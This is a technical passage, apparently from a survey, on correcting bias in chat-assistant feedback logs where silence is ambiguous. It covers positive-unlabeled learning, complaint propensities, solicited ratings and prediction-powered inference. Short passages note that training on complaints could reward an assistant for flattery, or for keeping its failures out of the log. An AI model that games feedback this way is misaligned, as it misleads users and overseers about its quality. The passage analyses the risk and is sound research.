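| Overall quality | 0.196 |
| Handling of the request | 0.264 |
| Goal achieved, from one to five | 0.307 |

Impersonal, factual prompts worked best for two reasons. First, a customer's profile can help a model predict the rating, but it also contains traits that affect whether the person responds, such as a habit of writing reviews, so an assessment based on it may violate exclusion. Chen and colleagues recommend recording such traits as covariates and keeping them out of the assessment. Second, a narrow question about whether the problem was solved leaves less room for other influences than a request for a general impression. The assessments did not need to be very accurate, since their average rank correlations with the ratings were only 0.29 to 0.39.

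The experiment was easier than a real deployment log in three ways. The width of 2.05 stars without a shadow variable implies that about 51% of ratings were missing, compared with 98.4% in the running example. The ratings also came from annotators who had read the dialogue, as the language model had, rather than from the customers. Most importantly, the researchers assigned the profiles to dialogues at random, so the messages gave a judge that read only the dialogue no information about the person whose response the model simulated. In a real log, a talkative customer's messages may reveal that they are the type to leave a rating.

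### Would exclusion hold in chat?

A judge's score for a chat response can easily depend on things that also influence clicking. Suppose two users are equally satisfied, one with a plain answer and one with a warm answer, but the warmth makes the second user more likely to click the heart. If the judge also scores warm answers higher, its score is related to clicking even among equally satisfied users. Asking the judge only whether the answer is correct would reduce the problem. An operator could also have another model rewrite every answer in the same flat tone before the judge reads it, or include warmth among the covariates and solve the equations separately for warm and plain answers.

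Users' messages raise a similar difficulty. "Thanks, that worked" is strong evidence of satisfaction, but users who write it may also be more likely to click than equally satisfied users who write nothing. Hiding later messages from the judge protects exclusion but weakens relevance.

Reducing satisfaction to yes or no can also violate exclusion. Among users who would give a thumbs-up, those whose problem was fully solved are probably happier than those who got a partial answer. If happier users click more, the check predicts clicking within the "satisfied" group, even when tone and personality don't affect the judge's verdict. Finer ratings would help, but they would require a more detailed shadow variable.

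Chen and colleagues provide a *sensitivity radius* for such violations. Among users with the same satisfaction and covariates, it allows the odds of silence for each assessment to differ from the overall odds by up to a chosen factor. Applying this method to the worked example gives:

| Allowed factor | Possible satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 1 (exclusion holds exactly) | 80% |
| 1.2 | 76% to 84% |
| 1.5 | 69% to 89% |
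| 2 | 52% to 97% |

Clicks are rare here, so a factor of 1.2 allows click rates roughly 20% above or below average. The method tolerates violations of that size, but a factor of two leaves a wide range. Meta's messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Some of that difference may reflect satisfaction, but its size suggests that an operator should not assume the remaining effects of wording are small.

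In the JD.com experiment, the researchers could test exclusion because they knew every rating. The test rejected it in about a quarter of the prompt-model combinations, although the differences in response rates were modest. An operator with an ordinary log has no ratings from silent users and can make only partial checks. If solving the equations gives a negative number of silent users, and chance does not explain it, the assumption is wrong. The same is true if two shadow variables give incompatible estimates, although two judges that both favour warm answers might give the same wrong estimate.

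When exclusion fails, weaker conditions may still provide some information. The published version of d'Haultfoeuille's *A new instrumental method for dealing with endogenous selection* (2010) derives sharp bounds under conditions that restrict the direction of a relationship without requiring that there be none. The paper applies this approach to the effects of making pupils repeat a year in French primary schools.

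### Proxies for hidden traits

Recommender researchers have used additional variables for a related problem, in which a hidden trait affects both what users see and how they rate it. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wealthy shoppers, who see more expensive products and also have higher standards. A recommender might therefore underrate expensive products. Wealth is unobserved, but the average price of a shopper's recent purchases can serve as a *proxy*.

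In the simplest example, without a proxy for the user's hidden trait, the probability that a user likes an item could be anywhere from 33% to 78%. A yes-or-no proxy adds the missing equation, leaving only one possible value. The proxy must be related to the hidden trait but have no separate connection with the rating. The full method first infers each user's hidden trait from the proxies and the items they have encountered, then uses the trait to predict ratings.

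On ratings of randomly chosen Yahoo! songs, the full method had a ranking score of 0.646, compared with 0.563 for ordinary matrix factorisation. A version without proxies reached 0.641, so most of the gain came from modelling the hidden trait. On the Coat data, the full method scored 0.574 and ordinary matrix factorisation scored 0.552, but the version without proxies scored 0.526.

A chat operator could use a similar method for traits such as patience, which might affect both users' satisfaction and how readily they click. The operator would need enough conversations from each user to infer the trait. The method would not correct for a user who clicks after bad answers and ignores good ones, because satisfaction with each answer directly affects whether that user clicks, and a stable trait can't account for satisfaction that changes from one answer to the next.

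## What can be learned when only complaints are recorded and silence is read as approval?

A shadow variable can recover both click rates from a log that holds thumbs up and thumbs down, but some products record only complaints. An operator can still rank responses correctly from such a log if dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain whichever response they received. To estimate how many users are dissatisfied, the operator also needs to know what fraction of dissatisfied users complain, which the log does not contain.

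Suppose the product in the running example has no thumbs-up button. The only feedback in the log is then the 800 complaints. Of the 99,200 responses that drew no complaint, 80,000 satisfied the user and 19,200 did not. An operator who reads silence as approval would estimate dissatisfaction at 0.8%, when the true rate is 20%.

Learning from such data is called *positive-unlabeled (PU) learning*. Bekker and Davis (2020) survey the field in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* and give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. The "positive" class is the one that gets labels, which here is the dissatisfied users. With hearts, or with the copies that Wang, Yang and colleagues use for their reward model, the positive class is the satisfied users, and some of the silent users are satisfied too. Reading silence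 as disapproval would then mean counting 99.9% of the messages from Meta's assistant as failures.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that positive-unlabeled (PU) data are always MNAR, because only one class can receive a label. A complaints-only log therefore lacks overlap, as a log of Love Reactions does. Satisfied users have no chance of being labeled, so ordinary inverse propensity weighting fails. PU methods instead estimate how many of the silent cases were dissatisfied and subtract their contribution.

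### When complaints are a random sample of dissatisfaction

Let d(x) be the probability that response x dissatisfies the user, which is 1 − p(x). Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every dissatisfied user has the same chance c of complaining, whatever the response. They call this assumption "selected completely at random", or SCAR. Since satisfied users don't complain,

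P(complaint | x) = d(x) × c.

A model trained to tell complaints from silence therefore learns the true probability of dissatisfaction multiplied by a constant, c. It ranks responses correctly without correction, and dividing its predictions by c gives the true probability. In the running example, 0.8% divided by 4% gives a 20% probability of dissatisfaction.

Elkan and Noto also give a way to correct the training data. Each complaint counts as one dissatisfied response, and each silent response counts as partly dissatisfied, with weight

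w = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g),

where g is its predicted chance of a complaint. In the running example, w is 24 × 0.008/0.992, or 19.4%, and the 99,200 silent responses contribute the missing 19,200.

Both corrections need c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the predicted chance of a complaint over the responses that received one. In a test on artificial data where 20% of the positive examples had labels, the estimate was 19.3%. The predicted chance equals c only if responses like those that drew complaints always leave the user dissatisfied. In the running example, all responses look alike and the model predicts 0.8% for each, so the estimate of c would be 0.8%, which implies that every user is dissatisfied. Real chat logs probably lie between these two cases, because the same answer can annoy one person and satisfy another.

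### Training without any confirmed approval

A classifier normally learns from its errors on both classes, but a complaints-only log has no response that is known to have satisfied anyone. The missing half of the training loss can be worked out from the rest. Let π be the share of responses that dissatisfy, and define four average losses:

- D⁺, on dissatisfying responses when the correct answer is "dissatisfied"
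- D⁻, on the same responses if the correct answer were "satisfied"
- S⁻, on satisfying responses when the correct answer is "satisfied"
- A⁻, on all responses if the correct answer were always "satisfied".

The loss to minimise is πD⁺ + (1 − π)S⁻. The operator can't compute S⁻ directly. But the log as a whole is a mixture of the two classes, so A⁻ = πD⁻ + (1 − π)S⁻. Substituting for the unknown term gives

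loss = πD⁺ + A⁻ − πD⁻.

Complaints supply D⁺ and D⁻ if they are a random sample of dissatisfaction, and the full log supplies A⁻. The estimate is then unbiased for any fixed classifier.

*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, introduced the first version of this estimator. It counted errors, so D⁺ and D⁻ add up to one and the formula shortens to 2πD⁺ + A⁻ − π. Using the short formula with a loss for which D⁺ and D⁻ don't add up to one introduces an unwanted penalty. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, where 90% of the unlabeled images were positive, classifiers trained with the widely used hinge loss labelled almost every image positive and were wrong about 10% of the time. Classifiers trained with a loss that meets the condition were wrong 1% to 9% of the time, depending on the digits.

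Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found a more serious problem with large neural networks. The loss on satisfying responses can't be negative, but a network can push its estimate, A⁻ − πD⁻, below zero by memorising the complaints. Suppose the network gives each of the 800 complaints a 99.99% probability of dissatisfaction and every other response 0.01%. With a logarithmic loss, A⁻ is about 0.07 and πD⁻ about 1.84, so the estimated loss is −1.77. The true loss is +1.77, because the network has missed all 19,200 dissatisfied users who stayed silent.

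Kiryo and colleagues replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

loss = πD⁺ + max(0, A⁻ − πD⁻).

Beyond that point, memorising the complaints further no longer lowers this part of the loss. Their training algorithm checks the difference on each small batch of examples and, if it has fallen too far below zero, takes a step that raises it. The corrected estimate is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes quickly as the data grow.

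One experiment trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled positive images and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the uncorrected loss, the network did well on new images early in training but finished worse than a network trained on 100 positive and 50 negative images. With the corrected loss, it finished better than both. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a non-negative estimator for data in which one class is much rarer and some positives are hard to distinguish from negatives. Both conditions probably hold for dissatisfaction in many chat logs.

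### Where the share of dissatisfied users comes from

These formulas need π, and a poor guess can make them useless for yes-or-no decisions. du Plessis and colleagues prove that classification fails if the assumed share is half the true share or less. With a logarithmic loss, the best prediction under the formula is d(x) multiplied by the assumed share over the true one. If the operator assumes 10% when the true share is 20%, every predicted probability is halved, so none exceeds 50% and the classifier calls every response satisfying. The predictions are still in the right order, so the error would do much less harm to a reward model used only for ranking.

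They also show that an accurate π matters most when the labelled class is rare. If most users are satisfied, errors in π therefore matter more when learning from complaints than from hearts, because hearts label the majority class.

Since c equals the complaint rate divided by π, estimating either one gives the other, but the log determines neither without a further assumption. Bekker and Davis list four such assumptions. The strongest is that the two classes never overlap. The weakest, irreducibility, here requires that the probability of dissatisfaction come arbitrarily close to 100% for some kind of response. If the worst kind of response dissatisfies only 60% of users, the highest complaint rate is 2.4% instead of 4%. An operator who used 2.4% as c would estimate overall dissatisfaction at 33%.

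All these assumptions attribute as much silence as possible to unexpressed dissatisfaction, so they tend to overstate π when they don't hold. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) compared nine estimators of π on data with randomly selected labels. Their average errors ranged from 8 to 37 percentage points, with Elkan and Noto's estimator at 27. The paper mentions labeling a small random sample as an alternative.

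### When the chance of complaining varies

People may complain more readily about some responses than others. The complaint rate is then

P(complaint | x) = d(x) × e0(x),

and the log identifies only the product. Suppose a coding answer dissatisfies 20% of users and 4% of those complain, while a poem dissatisfies 4% and 20% of those complain. Both draw complaints from 0.8% of users. This is the problem of two worlds with one log again, except that the operator now has one number for each kind of response instead of two.

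The ranking is no longer reliable either. The plain and flattering answers in the earlier example each received 80 thumbs down from 10,000 users, so a model trained on complaints would score them equally, even though the flattering answer disappointed 40% of its readers and the plain one 20%. As with Composer's broken tool calls, training could reward an assistant for keeping its failures out of the log.

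If the operator knew e0(x), the correction would be simple. Bekker and colleagues note that a complaint with propensity e represents 1/e dissatisfied responses, of which 1/e − 1 are silent. Their estimator therefore adds 1/e to the dissatisfied count for each complaint and subtracts 1/e − 1 from the satisfied count. At a propensity of 4%, each complaint adds 25 and removes 24, so 800 complaints and 99,200 silent responses become 20,000 dissatisfied and 80,000 satisfied. The propensities have to be accurate only for dissatisfied users, but errors there can badly distort the estimate. If the operator assumed 1%, each complaint would count as 100 dissatisfied responses, and the estimated dissatisfaction rate would be 80% instead of 20%.

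### Separating dissatisfaction from readiness to complain

Bekker and colleagues call labels "selected at random" when a positive example's chance of being labeled, its propensity, depends only on recorded features. That alone doesn't separate the propensity from the probability that an example is positive, so they also assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the class does. For a chat assistant, topic and frequency of use might affect which dissatisfied users complain, while the wording of a response affects only whether the user is satisfied. Complaints would then be a random sample of the unsatisfactory responses within each combination of topic and frequency, and the methods above would apply.

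To compare groups, the operator still needs c for each one. Bekker and Davis propose "local certainty", meaning that every group contains some examples certain to be positive. In their example, any web page with a "buy" button is commercial. Code that doesn't run might serve the same purpose for programming questions, but it is harder to think of a poem that everyone would dislike.

Bekker and Davis's method, SAR-EM, estimates which silent examples are probably positive, refits the class model and the propensity model, and repeats. Without a safeguard, it could settle on a propensity of 100% everywhere and a class model that only predicts complaints. That solution fits the log perfectly and treats all silence as approval. To discourage it, Bekker and Davis lower the predicted propensities in every round. SAR-EM still can't correct for flattery, because it assumes that the wording has no effect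 on who complains.

Under the *probabilistic gap* assumption, wording can matter in only one way. The more likely an example is to be positive, the more likely a positive example of that kind is to get a label. If a response that dissatisfies 20% of users has a complaint propensity of 4%, one that dissatisfies 40% might have a propensity of 8%. Their complaint rates are then 0.8% and 3.2%, so the ratio is too large but the order is correct. Bekker and Davis prove in their survey that this assumption always preserves the order. The assumption is plausible for errors that become more annoying as they become more obvious. The flattering answer violates the assumption because it disappoints more people but makes them less likely to complain.

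Another approach is to assume a mathematical form for the class probability and the propensity. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, model both as logistic curves with different parameters. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, explain that this identifies the two curves but not which one is the class probability and which is the propensity. An analyst could learn from the log that one factor is 20% and the other 4%, but not whether 20% of users are dissatisfied or 20% of dissatisfied users complain.

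To settle this, Rejchel and colleagues assume that the class model has the larger coefficients in total. They then fit both curves by minimising a single loss for predicting the labels. On 20 datasets, their method did about as well as existing ones or better. For a chat log, this assumption means that recorded features predict dissatisfaction more strongly than they predict complaining, which nothing in the log guarantees.

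Rare complaints also make it harder to use the shapes of the curves to separate dissatisfaction from the propensity to complain. At propensities of a few percent, a logistic curve is almost exponential. Any pair of curves then has an alternative that fits nearly as well, with d(x) replaced by 1 − d(x) and the propensity changed to compensate. For example, a response with 20% dissatisfaction and a 4% propensity becomes one with 80% and 1%. Because the swap applies to every response, choosing the wrong pair would reverse the whole ranking.

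### Can an operator test whether complaints are a random sample?

A test for whether the propensity is constant would be useful because, when it is, methods that estimate varying propensities can be less accurate and slower to train. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) compared one such method with a simpler one that assumes a constant propensity, using seven datasets where that assumption held. The simpler method was more accurate on four of them and tied on one, and it trained about 3 to 14 times faster.

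Their test uses the fact that, under SCAR, labelled examples have the same features as positive examples in general. It works as follows:

1. Take the share of positives as known, and train a model to predict which examples have labels.
2. Treat the labelled examples as positive, and add the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the share is right.
3. Draw random labels within this set many times, and measure how much the labelled examples differ from the whole set each time.
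4. Reject SCAR if the real labels differ more than the random ones usually do.

The test detected several kinds of departure from SCAR and kept false alarms under control on most of the datasets. The theoretical guarantee on false alarms assumes that step 2 finds exactly the right positives, which is unlikely when the classes overlap.

Suppose a log has 50,000 coding answers with 800 complaints and 50,000 poems with 200, and the operator knows that 20% of responses dissatisfy users. After step 2, the set would be 99% coding answers. Only 80% of the complaints are about coding, so the test would reject SCAR. But the log is compatible with SCAR if 32% of coding answers and 8% of poems dissatisfy users, and 5% of dissatisfied users complain in both cases. It is equally compatible with a violation of SCAR in which 20% of each dissatisfy users, and the propensity to complain is 8% for coding and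 2% for poems. No test can distinguish these cases from the log alone, even if it starts with the correct overall share of dissatisfying responses.

### Clicks on recommended items

Recommender systems often have only positive signals, such as clicks or purchases. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that people click on an item if they have seen it and it interests them. The chance of a click is therefore the chance of exposure, θ, times the chance that the item is relevant, γ. The paper's training loss has the same form as that of Bekker and colleagues, with 1/θ as the weight.

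Saito and colleagues show that two common methods give biased estimates of relevance. One gives all clicks the same extra weight, and the other gives more weight to items that the user has probably seen, so it performs poorly on obscure ones. The unbiased loss has a variance for each item proportional to γ(1/θ − γ). With the running example's dissatisfaction rate as γ and complaint rate as θ, that is 31 times the variance of asking every user. Saito and colleagues reduce the variance by clipping small propensities, which introduces some bias.

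On partly simulated film data, the unbiased loss beat the uncorrected one at every level of exposure bias tested, but its advantage shrank when the bias was severe. A second experiment used Yahoo! R3, treating songs with four or five stars as relevant and testing on ratings of randomly chosen songs. There, the unbiased loss improved three measures of the top five recommendations by 10% to 27% over the method that favours probable exposure. It also did better on the top five among the less popular half of the songs, though not on the single top recommendation.

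For this experiment, Saito and colleagues estimated exposure as the square root of each song's relative popularity. Popularity reflects both how much people like a song and how often they see it, so this estimate assumes a particular way of separating the two factors. In chat, one-off answers have no popularity to measure, and the unknown factor would be the chance that a satisfied user copies or likes the answer.

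### Training on complaints from real conversations

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints without estimating how many users are dissatisfied. Its data come from WildChat conversations, which GPT-4 labeled using criteria derived from conversations with thumbs ratings. Of 88,920 conversations, 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In 491 cases, the user was dissatisfied with one response and satisfied with a revised one.

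Training begins with those 491 pairs and then repeats three steps:

1. Take a response that a user complained about as the "rejected" one.
2. Have the current model write a new response after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve, and treat this as the "chosen" one.
3. Update the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

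The table compares DRIFT with two other methods after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples. SPIN treats responses that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected. In iterative DPO, the model generates both responses but receives the user's complaint only when generating the chosen one. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users. The AlpacaEval figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins.

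| Method | WildBench, 7B model | WildBench, 14B model | AlpacaEval, 7B model | AlpacaEval, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8% | 46.8% |

DRIFT did best on WildBench, while iterative DPO did slightly better on AlpacaEval with the larger model. With all roughly 11,000 dissatisfied examples, DRIFT led on both benchmarks at both model sizes. It also kept most of its advantage when the model wrote new responses without seeing the complaint, so the hints in the complaint don't explain most of the gains.

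The other 83% of conversations showed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues leave them out, so DRIFT never counts silence as approval. DRIFT also compares only responses to the same request, so if users complain more about code than poetry, that affects only how often each topic appears in training.

DRIFT does not correct for responses that disappoint people without prompting a complaint. The flattering answer would become a "rejected" example only as often as the plain one. The "chosen" response could also be flattering, since no user judges it. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that new responses have a positive probability of being better by some minimum amount. The benchmark gains suggest that they often are better, but neither benchmark measures whether the people who complained, or those who stayed silent, would have been more satisfied.

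## How far can randomly solicited ratings calibrate the rest?

If everyone answered when asked, a fairly small random sample of ratings would be enough to estimate both click rates. Most users will probably ignore the request, but the answers from those who respond can still narrow the plausible range for e1/e0 considerably. An operator also has several ways to learn about the people who don't answer.

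### Asking at random

Suppose the assistant in the running example asks for a rating after 2,000 responses chosen at random, and every user answers. About 1,600 say they are satisfied. As in Schnabel and colleagues' naive Bayes method, this estimate of 80% gives the propensities needed to correct the volunteered clicks:

e1 = 800/80,000 = 1%

e0 = 800/20,000 = 4%.

Sampling error in the 2,000 answers would leave e1 between about 0.98% and 1.02%, and e0 between about 3.7% and 4.4%.

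The random sample of rating requests has to cover every kind of interaction. If the request appears only when a user sends another message, people who leave after a bad answer never see it.

Anthropic shows a survey asking how Claude is doing in a random sample of eligible sessions of Claude Code, its coding tool. On three cloud platforms the default rate is 0.005, or one eligible session in 200, and elsewhere Anthropic sets the rate remotely. Users can change the rate or turn the survey off. At one session in 200, showing the survey 10,000 times would take about two million eligible sessions.

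This survey could not calibrate a reward model as described above. It asks about a whole session, whereas a thumbs-up concerns one response. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Anthropic records only the rating when a user answers. Users may then see a separate request to share the transcript, and Anthropic says it won't train its models on either the answers or the transcripts. Without transcripts, an analyst can't compare satisfaction across topics, and users who share theirs may not be typical.

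### When people refuse

When an operator requests ratings at random, the people asked are representative, but the people who answer may not be. Suppose the operator sends 10,000 requests and gets 2,000 answers, 80% of them positive. Then 1,600 people are satisfied, 400 are dissatisfied, and 8,000 are unknown. Satisfaction among everyone asked could be as low as 16%, if all the nonrespondents were dissatisfied, or as high as 96%, if all of them were satisfied.

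The sensitivity analysis used earlier for clicks is more useful here. The table shows how the estimates depend on which users are more willing to answer the rating request.

| Satisfied users' chance of answering, relative to dissatisfied users' | Satisfaction | e1 | e0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 89% | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| Equal | 80% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Twice | 67% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In every row, dissatisfied users are more likely to click than satisfied ones. The two groups would click at the same rate only if satisfied users were four times as likely as dissatisfied ones to answer when asked. The operator could not have told from the clicks alone whether the rates differed.

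The topic of a conversation can also affect who answers. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a tool for developers, says that rating a response sends Google the conversation, and tells users not to give feedback on conversations containing sensitive, confidential or personal information. Careful users would therefore refuse to rate more often when discussing their health or their employer's code. An operator can correct for this if the log records the topic and, among conversations on the same topic, satisfaction doesn't affect whether users refuse.

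Measuring refusal requires a record of every request. Organisations that use Claude Code can log an event when a survey appears and another when the user responds, and Anthropic gives both events the same ID. The refusal rate is then the share of surveys with no matching response.

### Finding out about the refusers

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a remedy in 1946 for surveys sent by post. They suggested drawing a random subsample of the people who had not replied and interviewing them in person. A chat operator could draw 400 of the 8,000 refusers and make a greater effort to reach them, perhaps with a payment. If all 400 answer and 70% are satisfied, the overall estimate is

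0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 70% = 72%.

The margin of error is about 3.6 points, nearly all of it from the follow-up, because each of those 400 people stands for 20 refusers. The method works well only if nearly everyone in the subsample answers. If 240 of the 400 did, and 80% of them were satisfied, the worst-case range would narrow from 16%–96% to 54%–86%, because about a third of users would still be unaccounted for. An interviewer in 1946 could ask about facts people still knew, whereas someone emailed two days after a chat may not remember the answer.

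Another remedy is to vary the request at random, which makes its form an instrument like the larger feedback button discussed earlier. Suppose an operator tries three versions, each on a random third of the users it asks:

| Request | Answer rate | Satisfied, among all who answer | Satisfied, among those the stronger request added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prompt | 20% | 80% | – |
| Prompt that stays on the screen | 40% | 77% | 74% |
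| Prompt with a small reward | 60% | 74% | 68% |

The last column assumes that anyone who would answer a weaker request would also answer a stronger one. Users who needed more persuasion were less satisfied, so the 80% from the small prompt is probably too high. Without any assumption about the remaining refusers, satisfaction lies between 44% and 84%. If satisfaction kept falling by six points with each further fifth of users, the overall rate would be 68%, but the data don't guarantee this. The column also assumes that the reward doesn't affect ratings, but a credit might lead users to rate more generously, or to click at random to collect it.

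Comparing early and late answerers takes the least effort, because it needs no extra requests. The analyst assumes that people who answer late resemble those who never answer. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 answers arrive immediately and are 82% positive, while 500 arrive later and are 74% positive. If those who never answer are like the late group, overall satisfaction is about 75%. The assumption is weak, since late answerers did answer. In a chat, the delay can also change the user's opinion, because a user who waits may have run the code and found that it doesn't work.

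### When asking changes the answer

Asking users for ratings can change what it is meant to measure. People may be politer when asked directly, or may notice faults they would have ignored. At Yahoo, listeners' volunteered and solicited ratings of the same songs agreed well, but a chat operator would have fewer such pairs to compare. If 1.6% of users click the feedback button without being asked, 10,000 requests would reach only about 160 of them, and some of those would not click it because they had already answered the request.

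Asking for a rating may also lower satisfaction by interrupting the user. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains that being asked to compare two answers breaks the momentum of detailed work. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that ratings could be lowest when the request is most disruptive.

The effect on later clicking is easier to measure. After a request, users may notice the feedback button for the first time, or feel they have already done their part. The operator chose whom to ask at random, so any later difference in click rates between those users and the rest, beyond chance, is due to the request. If the request raises e1 and e0 in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same. A rise in thumbs up alone could mean that the ratio has changed. The safest design randomises by user instead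 of by response, then calculates the propensities from the clicks of users who have never been asked.

### How many ratings a calibration needs

A single pair of propensities corrects the average but can leave the ranking of responses wrong, as the plain and flattering answers showed. Calibrating separately by topic or style takes many more ratings. With plentiful clicks, the standard error of log(e1/e0) in a group with m solicited ratings and satisfaction rate p is about

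1/√(m·p(1 − p)).

The table applies this at 80% satisfaction with 95% confidence. The last column assumes that one request in five gets an answer.

| Goal | Answers | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction to within 2 points | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| e1/e0 for one topic to within a factor of 1.25 | 480 | 2,400 |
| The same for each of 20 topics | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| The same for each combination of 20 topics and 5 styles | 48,000 | 240,000 |
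| Detecting a 13% difference in e1/e0 between two styles | 6,400 | 32,000 |

A 13% difference matters because it can reverse the order of two answers of similar quality. A few dozen ratings would be enough to detect an eightfold difference, such as the one between the plain and flattering answers.

There can also be too few volunteered clicks. If the 1,600 clicks in the running example were spread evenly over 100 combinations of topic and style, each combination would have about 16, and chance variation in those clicks alone could put e1/e0 off by a factor of 2.7. Distortions that depend only on the prompt do little harm in training, so an operator who mainly wants to train an assistant should focus its rating requests on differences in style.

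### Training with a few random ratings

Instead of calculating propensities by hand, an operator can let a training procedure choose whichever corrections work best on the random ratings. Recommender researchers developed several such methods, including learning to debias and AutoDebias. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* describes how these two work. Each round of training has three steps:

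1. Make a provisional update to the recommender on volunteered ratings, using the current propensities and imputed values.
2. Measure the provisional recommender's error on the random ratings, and adjust the propensities and imputed values to reduce it.
3. Update the recommender itself, using the adjusted values.

The random ratings therefore guide the correction, while the much larger set of volunteered ratings trains the recommender. AutoDebias also puts separate weights on the imputed values.

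*Balancing Unobserved Confounding* argues that this is not enough if something unrecorded influences both the ratings and which ones are missing. It adds another weight, w, to each volunteered rating. Training chooses these weights so that, as nearly as possible,

the sum of w × error/π̂ over volunteered ratings = the average error over random ratings,

while discouraging extreme weights. It then updates the recommender with the new weights and repeats.

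The next table gives results for matrix factorisation on Yahoo! R3 and Coat, the two datasets with ratings of randomly chosen items. The researchers trained with 2,700 random ratings from Yahoo! R3, compared with 311,704 volunteered ones, and with 232 random ratings from Coat. The top-five score is higher when the best items are among the first five suggestions.

| Training data or method | Yahoo! R3: AUC | Yahoo! R3: top five | Coat: AUC | Coat: top five |
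|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings only | 0.573 | 0.449 | 0.579 | 0.358 |
| Volunteered ratings only | 0.727 | 0.550 | 0.747 | 0.500 |
| Both, pooled | 0.730 | 0.554 | 0.750 | 0.503 |
| Weighting | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.760 | 0.509 |
| Doubly robust | 0.724 | 0.550 | 0.765 | 0.521 |
| AutoDebias | 0.741 | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.522 |
| AutoDebias with balancing | 0.749 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.544 |

There were far too few random ratings to train on alone, and simply adding them to the rest hardly helped. Using them to guide the correction raised the top-five score on Yahoo! R3 by 17%, and balancing added a further 4%. This is more encouraging for reward models than Saito's experiment, in which weighting did not improve the ranking. On Coat, AutoDebias was barely better than the ordinary doubly robust method. The experiments used a second random set of the same size to choose every method's settings,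 so the approach needs about twice as many random ratings as it trains on.

*AutoDebias* (2021) reports that its method still performed well with only 1% of the random ratings. With that few ratings, KD-Label, a rival method that also uses them, did about as well as an uncorrected model or worse.

To correct for satisfaction, a chat operator would have to adapt these methods so that the weights depend on which button the user clicked. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding* makes both π̂ and w depend on recorded features. In the running example, every click would therefore get the same weight, and the model would still predict 50%. Balancing would not reveal the problem, because at a prediction of 50% a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down have equal errors, so the average error on the clicks already matches that on the random ratings.

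### Prediction-powered inference

Random ratings can also correct a language-model judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average from a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases and a smaller number of true labels. With predictions f, N unrated responses and n rated ones, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of f over unrated responses − (1/n) × the sum of (f − Y) over rated responses.

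The second term measures how far the predictions are too high on average and removes the excess. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N),

where V₁ is the variance of the prediction errors, f − Y, and V₂ is the variance of the predictions. Survey statisticians know the formula as the difference estimator. It is also close to the doubly robust estimator with the same known propensity for every case.

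The earlier judge, which classifies 90% of satisfied and 90% of dissatisfied responses correctly, calls 74% of responses satisfying. On 2,000 randomly chosen responses with ratings, its verdicts would be about 6 points too low on average, and adding those 6 points gives an estimate of 80%. The margin of error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.75 for the ratings alone, so the judge makes 2,000 ratings about as informative as 3,200 would be without it.

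Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise. A judge that is right only 70% of the time would widen the margin to 2.3 points. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, when few cases have labels, predictions improve precision only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the truth. The paper also describes PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the predictions by a factor between zero and one, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. With enough data, PPI++ is never less precise than using the labels alone.

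The method does not work on volunteered clicks. Among the 1,600 clicks in the running example, the judge wrongly rejects 80 thumbs up and approves 80 thumbs down, so its errors cancel and the correction is zero. The estimate is 74%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, but the true figure is 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume in their basic method that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, which Song and colleagues equate with labels missing completely at random. In a test on house prices, Song and colleagues found that all the methods they compared gave biased estimates when labels were missing not at random. Solicited ratings have the same weakness if satisfaction affects who answers, and the margin of error does not account for refusals.

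Even if everyone answers, the judge must not be trained on the ratings used to correct it, or the margin of error will be too narrow. An operator who wants to use the same ratings for both needs cross-fitting. An operator who asks more often about rare topics must also record the probability of each request and weight the ratings accordingly, using one of the extensions that Song and colleagues list.

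### Choosing between two answers

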